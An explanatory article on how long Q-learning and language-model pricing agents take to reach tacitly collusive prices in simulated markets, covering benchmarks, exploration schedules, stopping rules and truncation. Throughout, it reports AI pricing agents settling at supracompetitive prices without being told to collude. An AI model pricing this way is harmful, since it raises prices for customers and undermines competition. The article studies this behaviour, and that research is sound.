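# How long pricing agents take to reach collusive prices, and whether short tests miss it

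## What is tacit collusion, and how is it studied with pricing agents?

Tacit collusion occurs when competing firms keep their prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. In an ordinary cartel, by contrast, the members meet, settle on a price and promise to keep to it. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes two widget merchants who discuss such a plan in a tavern and then drop it because price-fixing is illegal. They could still collude tacitly if each saw the other's price and kept their own high only because they expected the other to answer a cut today with a cut tomorrow.

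Economists developed the idea of tacit collusion for human managers. It has become pressing again because firms now use software that learns to set prices. Two such programs, each told only to earn as much as possible for its owner, might also end up colluding tacitly. The law on this is unsettled. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that such collusion does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against price-fixing, because courts look for an agreement and, in practice, for an act of communication. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, disagrees and develops a legal theory under which the antitrust laws do cover it.

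Researchers mostly use simulations to find out whether a pricing program colludes. They put two or more pricing agents in an artificial market and let them set prices repeatedly. Each round, in which every firm sets a price and sees the result, is called a period, and the number of periods in a simulation is its run length. A period has no fixed calendar length, but Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that it must be long enough for customers to react to a new price and for the profit to show. If a period is one hour, 50,000 periods take about six years.

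### High prices, and what holds them up

A price is supracompetitive when it is above the Bertrand–Nash price, the price at which no firm could gain by changing its own price alone if the firms competed only once. This competitive price can be above cost. When firms' products differ a little, each firm has customers who would stay with it at a slightly higher price, so it charges more than cost even without coordinating.

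Researchers use "collusion" in two senses, and the same prices can count as collusion in one sense but not the other. The broad sense depends only on the outcome, regardless of why prices are high. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) takes this sense from an earlier paper by Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, in which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce.

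In the 2019 article, Harrington defines collusion as firms following strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. These strategies produce high prices, but high prices can also have other causes. For example, if a firm successfully lobbies the government for a price floor, every firm in the market will charge a supracompetitive price even though no firm is threatening another.

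For learning programs, the most likely cause of high prices other than collusion is failure to learn a better strategy. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which set the pattern for most later work, illustrates this with an older simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning algorithms chose how much to produce. Output fell below the competitive amount, which pushes prices up, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But output fell even further when the algorithms had no memory and no regard for the future. An agent without memory cannot punish a rival, and an agent that ignores the future has no reason to fear punishment, so the high prices in those runs probably came from a failure to find the better strategy.

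Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, observe that an enforced cartel calls for a different remedy from prices that stay high because agents misread their market. They also argue that prices moving together are weak evidence of punishment. In the standard test market, a firm that cares only about this period's profit will still follow a rival's price cut, by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut, because its own best price has fallen. Stronger evidence has to come from how a rival would respond to a cut that did not happen in ordinary play, so researchers force one agent to cut its price and observe the response.

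### The standard test market

Calvano and colleagues set out a small artificial market that Frick, Fish and colleagues and Tran and Yu all took over, which makes their results unusually easy to compare. Two firms each sell their own version of a product. A unit costs 1 to make, and both versions have a quality of 2. Customers buy from one firm, from the other, or not at all. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of customers is

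$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

and its profit for the period is (p₁ − 1)q₁. Economists call this logit demand. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The figure 0.25, usually written μ, measures how different the two products are in customers' eyes. As μ shrinks towards zero the products become interchangeable, and the slightest undercut takes the whole market.

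Two prices serve as benchmarks. A firm acting alone raises its price until the extra margin no longer makes up for the customers it loses. With this demand, that happens when its margin, p − 1, equals 0.25/(1 − q). When both firms satisfy this condition, they charge the Bertrand–Nash price, about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge more, because it would lose only the customers who stop buying altogether, not those who switch between its products. The condition becomes p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − 2q), which gives the monopoly price, about 1.92, where the firms' joint profit is highest. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from roughly 6 per cent at the Bertrand–Nash price to 27 per cent at the monopoly price.

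Each firm earns 0.2229 per period at the lower benchmark and 0.3375 at the higher one. *Market Signal Injection* (2026), a paper on manipulating language-model pricing agents through the text they receive, derives the same values for this market.

With the two profits in hand, Calvano and colleagues define the measure that most of the field reports, the profit gain:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

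Here π̄ is the average profit per firm over the periods studied, πᴺ is the Bertrand–Nash profit and πᴹ is the monopoly profit. Δ is 0 under competitive pricing and 1 under full collusion. If firms earn an average profit of 0.30 per period, Δ is (0.3000 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or 0.67.

Δ measures profit, so it does not rise in proportion to price. Because profit flattens out near the monopoly price, two firms that both charge 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, already have a Δ of 0.71. Above the monopoly price, Δ falls. Tran and Yu found that a small language model, before any training on the task, charged so much that it earned 0.13 times the Bertrand–Nash profit. This puts Δ at about −1.7, even though the price was far above the competitive level.

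Agents can also show a modestly positive Δ without having learned anything. The agents of Calvano and colleagues choose from 15 evenly spaced prices that do not include the exact Bertrand–Nash price, and two agents that settle on the nearest price above it show a Δ of about 0.12. Agents that pick prices at random show a Δ of about 0.4 by Frick's benchmark, because most of the allowed prices lie above the competitive one. Learning programs often begin by picking at random, so they can look mildly collusive early in a run, before they have learned anything.

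### The temptation to undercut

Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92 and one considers a cut. If its rival stays at 1.92, the firm maximizes its profit for that period by charging about 1.66. The table shows the effects of this cut in that period.

| Prices | Firm's share of customers | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 1.47 (Bertrand–Nash) | 47% | 0.223 | 0.223 |
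| Both at 1.92 (monopoly) | 36% | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm at 1.66, rival at 1.92 | 62% | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The cut raises the firm's profit by 0.074, or 22 per cent, and leaves the rival worse off than under open competition. If the firms set prices only once, the firm would make the cut. The rival would have the same reason to cut, and only at the Bertrand–Nash prices could neither firm raise its profit by changing its own price alone.

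When firms set prices repeatedly, each has to consider how its rival will respond. How much that response matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a firm places on the next period's profit relative to this one's. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that one euro next period is worth δ euros now, and that δ equals 1/(1 + R) for a firm that can borrow and lend freely at interest rate R.

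The simplest threat is permanent. Both firms charge 1.92 until somebody undercuts, and from then on both charge 1.47 for ever. A firm that keeps to the high price collects 0.3375 in every period, worth 0.3375/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that undercuts collects 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in each period afterwards, worth 0.4117 + 0.2229δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

$$\delta\;\geq\;\frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229}\;\approx\;0.39$$

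which agrees with the threshold of about 40 per cent that Calvano and colleagues report. Their agents use a discount factor of 0.95, far above it. At that value the loyal firm's profits are worth 6.75 and the undercutter's 4.65.

A threat must also be credible to work. Ivaldi and colleagues state two conditions: the punishment must cost the undercutter enough, and carrying it out must be in the firms' own interest. A return to the Bertrand–Nash price meets the second condition, since no firm can do better by leaving that price on its own. Even a short price war can sustain high prices in this market. At a discount factor of 0.95, a single period of Bertrand–Nash pricing costs the undercutter 0.95 × 0.1146, or 0.109, which exceeds the 0.074 it gained by undercutting.

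The threshold depends on the market. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that it is 1/2 for two firms selling an identical product and 1 − 1/n for n firms, so three firms need a discount factor of at least two-thirds. When two firms sell identical products, a tiny undercut doubles a firm's profit, whereas in the logit market the best undercut adds only 22 per cent because some customers stay with the more expensive product. Punishment is also milder in the logit market, since firms still earn something at the Bertrand–Nash price, but the smaller gain from undercutting outweighs this, so the threshold is lower.

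The theory assumes that firms make this calculation, which learning programs do not. Still, the discount factor affects the programs roughly as the theory predicts. When Calvano and colleagues lowered it to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 0.80 to 0.16, hardly more than the coarse price grid can produce alone. The match is imperfect, because the decline began well above the 0.40 threshold and the profit gain crept up again at still lower discount factors. They attribute that rise to a side effect of the discount factor on how fast the programs overwrite old information.

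Repeated-game theory can identify which outcomes can last, but not which of them a particular adaptive process will reach, as *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, charging 1.92 forever is stable if the right threat deters undercutting, but so is charging 1.47 forever, and so are many prices in between. The theory also doesn't predict how many periods the process will take, so researchers have to build the agents and run them to find out both.

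### Two kinds of pricing agent

The agents in the older work learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning, usually with a method called Q-learning. A Q-learning agent begins with no knowledge of demand or of its rival. It keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each price it might charge in each situation it might face. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 situations with 15 possible prices in each, so the table has 3,375 entries, and the agent updates one per period. At first it picks prices at random to learn, and over time it increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimated value. It treats its rival as part of its surroundings, although the rival is learning too. Pairs of these agents usually took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and they settled at high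 prices.

The newer kind is a large language model, a system of the sort behind ChatGPT, that receives its task in words. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, each agent gets a fresh prompt every period. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise profit in the long run, the marginal cost, advice against pricing above a certain ceiling, and both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods. It also includes notes the model wrote one period earlier, because a language model retains nothing between calls. The model then explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. The prompt doesn't suggest colluding or retaliating, or reveal that the rival is a program. The main experiments use the words "in the long run" in place of a numerical discount factor. Fish and colleagues multiplied quantities by 100 and varied the currency unit, because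 a language model, unlike a Q-learning table, may respond to how numbers look. Their runs lasted 300 periods, and prices were supracompetitive by the last 50.

The two kinds overlap somewhat. Tran and Yu, for example, took small language models and trained them further by reinforcement learning inside the market. But the two kinds differ greatly in how long they can be expected to take to reach collusive prices, because a Q-learning agent has to fill its table from experience, while a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text, some of it about pricing, before the first period.

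So researchers have judged one kind of agent on hundreds of thousands of periods and the other on a few hundred. If Calvano and colleagues had stopped at period 300, their agents would still have been choosing prices almost entirely at random. Slow learning can also keep prices high at first. In a market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues found that simple learning programs that see only their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to come down to competitive prices, so a short test would have found high prices that later disappeared. In the worked example above, two agents charging 1.92 might be deterred by the prospect of a price war, or they might not have tried 1.66 yet. Both cases produce the same prices until one of the agents tries it.

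## Why do Q-learning agents need hundreds of thousands of periods?

Q-learning agents are slow because they learn about each price in each situation separately, and because the rival they are learning about keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues knew this when they chose the method, but they were more interested in what the agents would eventually learn than in how fast. Most of the delay comes from the arithmetic of a single learning step.

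### One step of learning

Each of the table's 3,375 entries estimates the total discounted profit an agent will earn if it charges a certain price after a particular pair of prices in the previous period, and then charges the price with the highest estimate in every later period. The 15 allowed prices run from 1.43 to 1.97 in steps of about 0.04.

In each period the agent looks up the situation, charges a price, collects its profit and sees what the rival charged. It then corrects the entry it has just used:

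$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here s is the situation, a the price charged, π the profit and s′ the new situation. The fresh estimate in square brackets is the profit just earned plus the highest entry for the new situation, multiplied by the discount factor, δ = 0.95. The learning rate, α, sets how far the entry moves towards the fresh estimate. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analyse most closely, α is 0.15, so each update keeps 85 per cent of the old value.

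The table also needs starting values. Calvano and colleagues gave each price the value it would earn if the rival picked its prices at random for ever. A price of 1.66 starts at 6.15, and the highest starting value is 6.28, for a price of 1.58. If both firms charge the Bertrand–Nash price for ever, it is worth 4.46 to each of them, and the monopoly price is worth 6.75.

Suppose both firms charged 1.93 last period, the allowed price closest to the monopoly price. The agent now randomly tries 1.66 while the rival stays at 1.93, and it earns 0.414. If the agent has never been in this new situation (1.66 against 1.93), the highest entry there is still 6.28. The fresh estimate is then 0.414 + 0.95 × 6.28, or 6.38, and the corrected entry is 0.85 × 6.15 + 0.15 × 6.38, or 6.19.

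The agent earned 0.414 instead of the 0.337 it would have made at 1.93, which raised one entry by 0.03 and left the other 3,374 unchanged. It learned nothing about charging 1.62 or 1.70 in the same situation, or about charging 1.66 when the last prices were 1.89. A human manager would assume that neighbouring prices have similar effects, but Q-learning, as Frick points out, treats prices as labels with no order.

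Agents are also slow to learn the later consequences of a price. Each update extends only one period ahead, so if the rival answers a price cut with a price war, the losses first lower the entries for the war itself. They lower the entry for the original cut only when the agent makes that cut again. Suppose the highest entry for the situation after the cut has dropped from 6.28 to 5.50. The new estimate for the cut is then 5.64, but the next time the agent makes the cut, the entry for it falls only from 6.19 to 6.10. The agent has to make the same cut in the same situation eleven times before the entry comes within 0.1 of the new estimate.

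### How often an agent returns to an entry

An agent that always charged the price with the highest estimated value would leave most entries in its Q-table unchanged. Calvano and colleagues therefore made their agents choose a price at random with probability e^(−βt) in period t, and the price with the highest estimated value otherwise. A larger β makes random choices fade faster. The table shows the share of random choices at β = 10⁻⁵, the middle of the range they tested, and at β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the value in their main experiment.

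| Period | β = 10⁻⁵ | β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 67% |
| 300,000 | 5% | 30% |
| 500,000 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 850,000 | 0.02% | 3% |

(The paper itself gives 14 per cent for period 100,000 at β = 10⁻⁵, but its formula reaches that figure only at period 200,000.)

From this schedule one can work out how many visits an entry gets. Take the entry for charging 1.66 after both firms charged 1.93. To land on it purely by chance, the agent needs three random choices to come out right: both firms' prices in one period and its own price in the next. Around period t each choice is random with probability e^(−βt), and a random choice hits the required price one time in 15. The chance of a visit is therefore about e^(−3βt)/15³, and adding this up over all periods gives

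$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-3\beta t}}{15^3}=\frac{1}{15^3\,(1-e^{-3\beta})}$$

At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ this is about 25 visits. Calvano and colleagues report about 20. The two figures agree if we count only random choices that differ from the price the agent would have charged anyway, which multiplies 25 by (14/15)³.

Twenty visits are enough to replace nearly all of the starting value, which then makes up only about 4 per cent of the entry. Calvano and colleagues regarded four visits as barely enough and took that as their lower limit, which corresponds to a β of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. After four updates, the starting value would still account for 32 per cent of an entry, even with a faster learning rate of 0.25.

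But the size of the table explains only part of the delay. Frick calculates that if both agents always picked at random, 20 visits per entry would take 3,375 × 20 = 67,500 periods. The agents in the simulations took at least several times as long, and usually more than ten times as long.

### Learning about a rival that is also learning

In an unchanging environment, a single Q-learning agent's table converges to the correct values under fairly mild conditions, chiefly that the agent keeps visiting every entry. Nobody has proved anything comparable for several agents that learn at once. Each agent's best price depends on what the others do, and their behaviour changes as they learn.

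Each agent explores by choosing some prices at random, which adds noise to what the other learns. If an agent and its rival both charge 1.93, the agent earns 0.337. If the rival randomly picks 1.43 instead, the agent earns 0.101. Both results go into the same entry, and at a learning rate of 0.15 the last seven visits determine about two-thirds of its value, so a few unlucky draws can make a good price look bad. A lower learning rate would average over more visits, but the agent would then need more visits to replace the starting values.

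More exploration cannot solve this, because an agent cannot learn some things from a rival that picks prices at random. Frick makes this point about punishment. Nothing the agent charges today affects what such a rival charges tomorrow, so the agent does best by charging about 1.58 in every situation and gains nothing by punishing a low price or rewarding a high one. It can discover that price cuts lead to price wars only when the rival's price depends on past prices, which requires the rival to choose mostly from its Q-table.

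Under the visit formula, nine-tenths of the purely random visits to an entry take place before the share of random choices has fallen to 46 per cent, whatever the value of β. An agent therefore learns most of what it knows about rarely visited situations while its rival is still choosing at random about half the time or more. That knowledge is out of date once the rival becomes predictable, and by then the agent seldom revisits those situations to correct it.

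In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the market model used by Calvano and colleagues. As the agents chose prices at random less often, their visits concentrated around the prices each pair was converging on. Other entries in their Q-tables kept their starting values or were based on only a few samples. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this narrowing a visitation funnel.

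A rough count for β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ shows how unevenly an agent's later random choices are spread across situations. The share of random choices falls to 10 per cent at about period 576,000, after which an agent makes about 25,000 more of them. If the two agents have more or less settled on their prices by then, each tries every alternative from that position on the order of a thousand times. In a situation that one random choice has created, it tries each price perhaps five times. An entry that takes three random choices to reach has about a one-in-forty chance of another visit. The agents therefore learn a good deal about what follows a single price cut but very little about situations further from their settled prices.

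### How long the agents took

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate (α) and β. They counted a session as settled once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions settled. Sessions took about 400,000 periods to settle when exploration was limited and several million when it was very extensive. At the midpoint of their range, with α = 0.125 and β = 10⁻⁵, the average was 850,000.

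These times seem to follow the exploration schedule closely. At β = 10⁻⁵, only about one choice in 5,000 is still random by period 850,000. If the figure of 400,000 belongs to the fastest schedule Calvano and colleagues tested, β = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the share at that point was similar, about one in 3,000. They say the agents settled only once experimentation had almost ended. The need for hundreds of thousands of periods is thus in good part a result of the β that the researchers chose, not a fixed property of the market.

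A higher β would have shortened the runs by reducing exploration. The profit gain stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across the whole range tested, so faster schedules also produced high prices. But with less exploration, the agents learned less about their market, and fewer pairs ended up with strategies that were best replies to each other.

A second experiment in the same paper also suggests that exploration causes most of the delay. Calvano and colleagues took agents that had settled, paired them with new partners and switched off random choice. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent and then climbed most of the way back, and learning ended in less than a tenth of the original time. The comparison is imperfect because these agents started with tables they had already filled. Still, they had to adapt to an unfamiliar rival, and without random choices they did so in tens of thousands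 of periods.

One session takes a few seconds on a computer, but in a live market where a period lasts an hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. The agents' objective also gives almost no weight to profit that far in the future. At a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 periods away counts for 0.6 per cent of profit today. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in Management Science, therefore concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. Training the agents in a simulator first would avoid the wait, but the fall to 20 per cent with new partners suggests that much of what they learn applies only to the rival they trained with.

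### More firms, more prices, longer memory

Each extra firm adds another price to every situation, which makes the Q-table 15 times as large. Calvano and colleagues simulated three and four firms while keeping β at 4 × 10⁻⁶. The visit counts in the table below come from extending the formula above to more firms.

| Firms | Entries per agent | Random visits per entry | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
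| 2 | 3,375 | 25 | 85% |
| 3 | 50,625 | 1.2 | 64% |
| 4 | 759,375 | 0.07 | 56% |

With four firms, most table entries never receive a purely random visit, yet the agents still settle at prices well above the competitive level, so high prices evidently don't require a well-filled table. A fuller table does seem to raise prices further, because the profit gain rose to nearly 75 per cent when Calvano and colleagues made exploration fade more slowly for three firms and lowered the learning rate to match. Giving three firms the same 25 visits per entry as two would require a β twenty times smaller, which would make exploration last twenty times as long.

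A longer memory also enlarges each firm's table. Two firms that remember two periods instead of one need 759,375 entries each, as many as each of four firms with a one-period memory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives the general rule that the number of situations is the number of prices raised to the power of the number of firms times the number of periods remembered. For five sellers, 20 prices and a memory of three periods, this comes to 20¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ situations, more than any agent could visit.

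A finer price grid also enlarges the table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the number of prices from 15 to 200 while keeping training at 2 million periods. On a scale where 0 is the Bertrand–Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average final price fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. They read the decline as a sign that coordination weakens when the agents spread the same amount of exploration over more situations.

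There may be even less coordination on the finest grids than this suggests. A table for 200 prices has 8 million entries, so at least three-quarters of them never changed in 2 million periods. A score of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is also the best price against a rival that picks at random. With 100 or more prices, nearly every pair ended at almost exactly the same level. Most likely, these agents were still pricing much as they had learned to during the random phase. Their prices were above the competitive level, but probably not because they had learned to collude.

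Calvano and colleagues let their agents run until they settled, and found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices. Two firms that both charge 1.58 have a profit gain of about 38 per cent. The two studies differ in other respects, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods, but one would expect a lower profit gain in their study if their agents, which had a fixed run length, stopped before they had settled.

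### When firms take turns

All the agents so far set their prices at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, considered this unrealistic for competing programs and had two Q-learning agents take turns, following a model by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Firm 1 changes its price in odd periods and firm 2 in even periods, so each price lasts two periods. Each agent's update therefore counts two periods of profit before it looks up the next entry in its Q-table.

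The table is much smaller when firms take turns setting prices, because each agent responds only to its rival's current price and can ignore its own last price. In Klein's main experiment, the firms choose among seven prices from 0 to 1, so the table has 7 × 7 = 49 entries, compared with 3,375 in the simultaneous game.

Klein fixed the run length in advance, at up to 500,000 periods, and reduced exploration to fit, with the share of random choices falling from 100 per cent at the start to 0.1 per cent halfway through. The run length therefore does not measure how long the agents needed. In 667 of 1,000 runs of this length, the agents earned more than the competitive benchmark and each was playing a best reply to the other. In 241 of these runs, they charged the monopoly price. The runs that did not end in mutual best replies generally showed price cycles, in which the agents undercut each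 other step by step until one jumped back to a high price.

The small size of the table makes this useful evidence about why learning is slow. By the same calculation as before, each of the 49 entries gets about 185 purely random visits in 500,000 periods, over seven times as many as in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. A third of the runs still failed to reach mutual best replies. Too little exploration is very unlikely to be the reason. That leaves the difficulty of learning about a rival that is also learning. Q-learning also always settles on one price per situation, while some of the equilibria in this model require firms to randomise.

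With 25 prices instead of seven, Klein's agents almost never reached mutual best replies within 500,000 periods. Most runs ended in price cycles in which the same firm always bore the cost of raising the price first while the other benefited. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. The finer grid also cut the number of random visits per entry from about 185 to 14, so it is unclear whether the cycles would have survived longer exploration. When the agents could also respond to their own last price, they earned slightly higher profits but took longer to learn. Siegieda simulated the same framework and also found that only a minority of runs ended at the monopoly price, while others ended at other fixed prices or in incomplete cycles.

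Real firms probably neither change prices at the same time nor take strict turns. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two agents change prices at random times and varied how often the changes coincided. Each agent made a million updates with β = 10⁻⁵. When the agents could see the rival's current price, they reached high profits even if they never changed prices at the same time. When they saw only the rival's average price since their own last change, and their changes rarely coincided, their final profits were barely above those of agents that price at random. Exploration had practically ended by the last update, so a longer run would probably not have changed this result, though reducing exploration more slowly might have.

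## When does a simulation count as finished, and what would an earlier stop have shown?

Two learning agents are not guaranteed to settle, so researchers need a rule for ending a run. These rules differ a good deal, and the choice affects both the settling times researchers report and the prices they find.

### The stopping rules in use

Calvano and colleagues could read each agent's whole strategy from its Q-table, so they based their stopping rule on strategies. Nobody can look up what a language model would charge in every situation, so studies of such agents use prices instead. Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, had two GPT-4 agents compete in a market with a Bertrand–Nash price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* used DeepSeek models in the standard test market. Fish and colleagues fixed the run length in advance, as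 did Frick, and neither study tested whether the agents had settled.

| Study | When a run counts as settled | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Neither agent's preferred price changes in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods | 1 billion periods |
| Han and colleagues | Each price stays within 0.1 of a fixed value in 396 of 400 rounds, or within a range of 2 for 800 rounds | 2,000 rounds |
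| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | The sellers' prices stay within 5% of each other for 100 periods | 1,000 periods |
| Fish and colleagues | No test; results come from the last 50 periods | 300 periods |
| Frick | No test; results come from the last 5,000 periods | 50,000 periods in the main experiment |

Frick considered other stopping rules but chose to run simulations for a fixed length. Engineers often stop training a program once its reward has stayed above some threshold, but for pricing agents this could amount to requiring high prices before a simulation can end. Stopping once prices stabilise could end a simulation too early, because agents may still be revising their strategies while their prices hold steady.

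Han and colleagues' second test is very loose. A range of 2 spans the whole gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so two agents picking prices at random between 6 and 8 would pass. The test is meant for agents that repeatedly held a steady price for several rounds, undercut each other in a short price war and then drifted back to roughly the old level. Most of the experiments passed the stricter test, so the loose one probably matters little for the main results.

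The rule in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* compares the sellers' prices with each other, not with their own past prices. Sellers can therefore meet it while their prices drift downwards together, but never while their prices hold steady 6 per cent apart. In one run, a patient agent and an agent told to care only about immediate profit met the rule at period 103. The 100-period count must therefore have begun around period 4, although the agents were exploring until period 10 and their prices became stable only around period 25. Pairs in which both agents cared only about immediate profit also met the rule, at the competitive price of 1.47. Meeting the rule therefore doesn't indicate collusion, and the paper checks the price level separately.

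### How much of the settling time is the window?

A rule that requires 100 stable periods cannot end a run before period 100, even if the agents settle immediately. Han and colleagues' stricter rule has a minimum of 400 rounds, longer than an entire run in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

With language models, the 100-period window can make up much of the reported time. In one run from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient sellers' prices settled after period 76, and the run met the rule at period 176. Such pairs took 195 periods on average, and groups of four sellers took 542, or 2.8 times as long. If the window is subtracted from both averages, four sellers took about 4.6 times as long as two.

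The simulations also had an upper limit of 1,000 periods. Groups of five sellers never met the rule within that limit, and their prices at that point were only 3 per cent above the competitive level. Collusion among five may be impossible for these agents, or it may just take longer than 1,000 periods. The second explanation is plausible because adding a fourth seller had already raised the average time to meet the rule from 208 periods to 542. The limit is probably so low because a full run took two to three days of computing.

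The window of 100,000 periods for Q-learning is also a choice. In the January 2019 version of their paper, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues required only 25,000. It is unclear whether their published settling times include the window. In the online appendix, they report that agents without memory settled in 5,000 periods, which is shorter than the window and suggests that they counted only up to the start of the stable stretch. The figure is still puzzling, because under the stated exploration schedule 61 per cent of choices would be random at period 5,000. Including or excluding the window changes the average of 850,000 periods at the midpoint of their range by about 12 per cent at most.

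A bigger concern is that 100,000 unchanged periods don't show that the agents have learned good prices. At that midpoint, each agent makes about 13 random choices during the stable stretch if the stretch begins at period 850,000, and about 35 if it ends there. A preferred price can change only in a situation that the agents visit, so most of the 225 preferred prices stay the same because the agents have stopped visiting those situations, whether or not the prices are good.

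The 2019 version mentions another possible standard, which requires that no entry in the table change by more than a set percentage. This would be stricter, since the estimates can keep changing while the preferred prices stay the same. But entries that the agents no longer visit would pass this test too.

### Stable strategies, stable prices and equilibria

An agent's strategy can be fixed while its price keeps changing. Suppose both agents have learned to charge 1.82 after both charged 1.78, and 1.78 after both charged 1.82. Their prices will alternate forever. Calvano and colleagues suggest that two-period cycles may be a way of staying close to a price that the grid does not offer, which would be 1.80 in this example.

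Two fixed strategies also need not form an equilibrium, which requires each to be a best reply to the other. The table divides the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment by both properties, using the shares that Calvano and colleagues report.

| Prices after settling | Mutual best replies | Not mutual best replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 432 | 211 | 643 |
| Two-period cycle | 70 | 168 | 238 |
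| Longer cycle | 3 | 116 | 119 |
| Total | 505 | 495 | 1,000 |

In all 1,000 sessions the two agents' strategies were stable, but only 643 sessions had constant prices and only 505 were in equilibrium. A researcher who waited for constant prices would never have stopped the other 357 sessions, although 73 of them were already in equilibrium. The same rule would have accepted 211 sessions in which at least one agent could still have done better by changing its strategy.

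The mistakes were usually small. Across all sessions, an agent lost on average about 0.2 per cent of its discounted profit by not playing a best reply, often because it chose the allowed price just above or below the ideal one. The longer cycles look more like a real failure to coordinate, with a profit gain of 79 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for constant prices.

### Profits while the agents are still learning

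Truncation means ending a run before behaviour has settled. Its effects are easiest to see in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, where β is 4 × 10⁻⁶. The agents there probably needed over two million periods to settle, because random choices take until about period 2.1 million to become as rare as they are at period 850,000 under the midpoint schedule. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) used the same learning settings and stopping rule in a market with changing demand, and reports an average of 2.33 million periods to settle.

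Calvano and colleagues plotted the average profit gain, Δ, as the agents learned. It starts fairly high, falls as random choices become less common and then climbs towards its final value of 0.85. It starts high because the agents choose prices at random early on, and 13 of the 15 allowed prices are above the Bertrand–Nash price. The demand formula implies that two agents choosing uniformly at random from the 15 prices earn 0.280 each on average. This gives a Δ of about 0.50, somewhat more than Frick's benchmark of 0.4.

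To remove this effect, Calvano and colleagues drew a second curve. It shows the profit gain that the agents would have if they explored on the same schedule but otherwise always charged the allowed price just below Bertrand–Nash, about 1.47. If ε is the share of random choices, the benchmark is approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}=0.50\,\varepsilon^2+0.13\times 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-0.02\,(1-\varepsilon)^2$$

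The first term covers periods when both agents choose at random, the second covers periods when only one does, and the third covers periods when neither does. The last coefficient is slightly negative because the grid price of 1.47 is a little below the exact competitive price.

The same calculation works for any other price the agents might charge when not exploring. The table compares the benchmark with two alternatives: 1.58, the best price against a rival that picks at random, and 1.93, the allowed price closest to the monopoly price.

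| Period | Random choices | Δ if agents otherwise charge 1.47 | Δ if 1.58 | Δ if 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 67% | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 500,000 | 14% | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.99 |

Calvano and colleagues found that actual profits rose above the benchmark very soon, modestly at first and then by more. They conclude that the agents start to collude long before they settle. This is plausible because profits depend on the few situations that the agents regularly reach, while the stopping rule covers all 225. A pair can earn high profits while its preferred prices in rarely visited situations are still changing.

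But the early part of the excess may not be collusion. Two agents that had learned only to charge 1.58, the best reply to random pricing, would have a Δ of 0.45 at period 100,000, above the benchmark of 0.28. This explanation becomes weaker as random choices fade, because each agent then faces a rival charging a similar price, and 1.58 is not the best reply to that. It also cannot explain a final Δ of 0.85.

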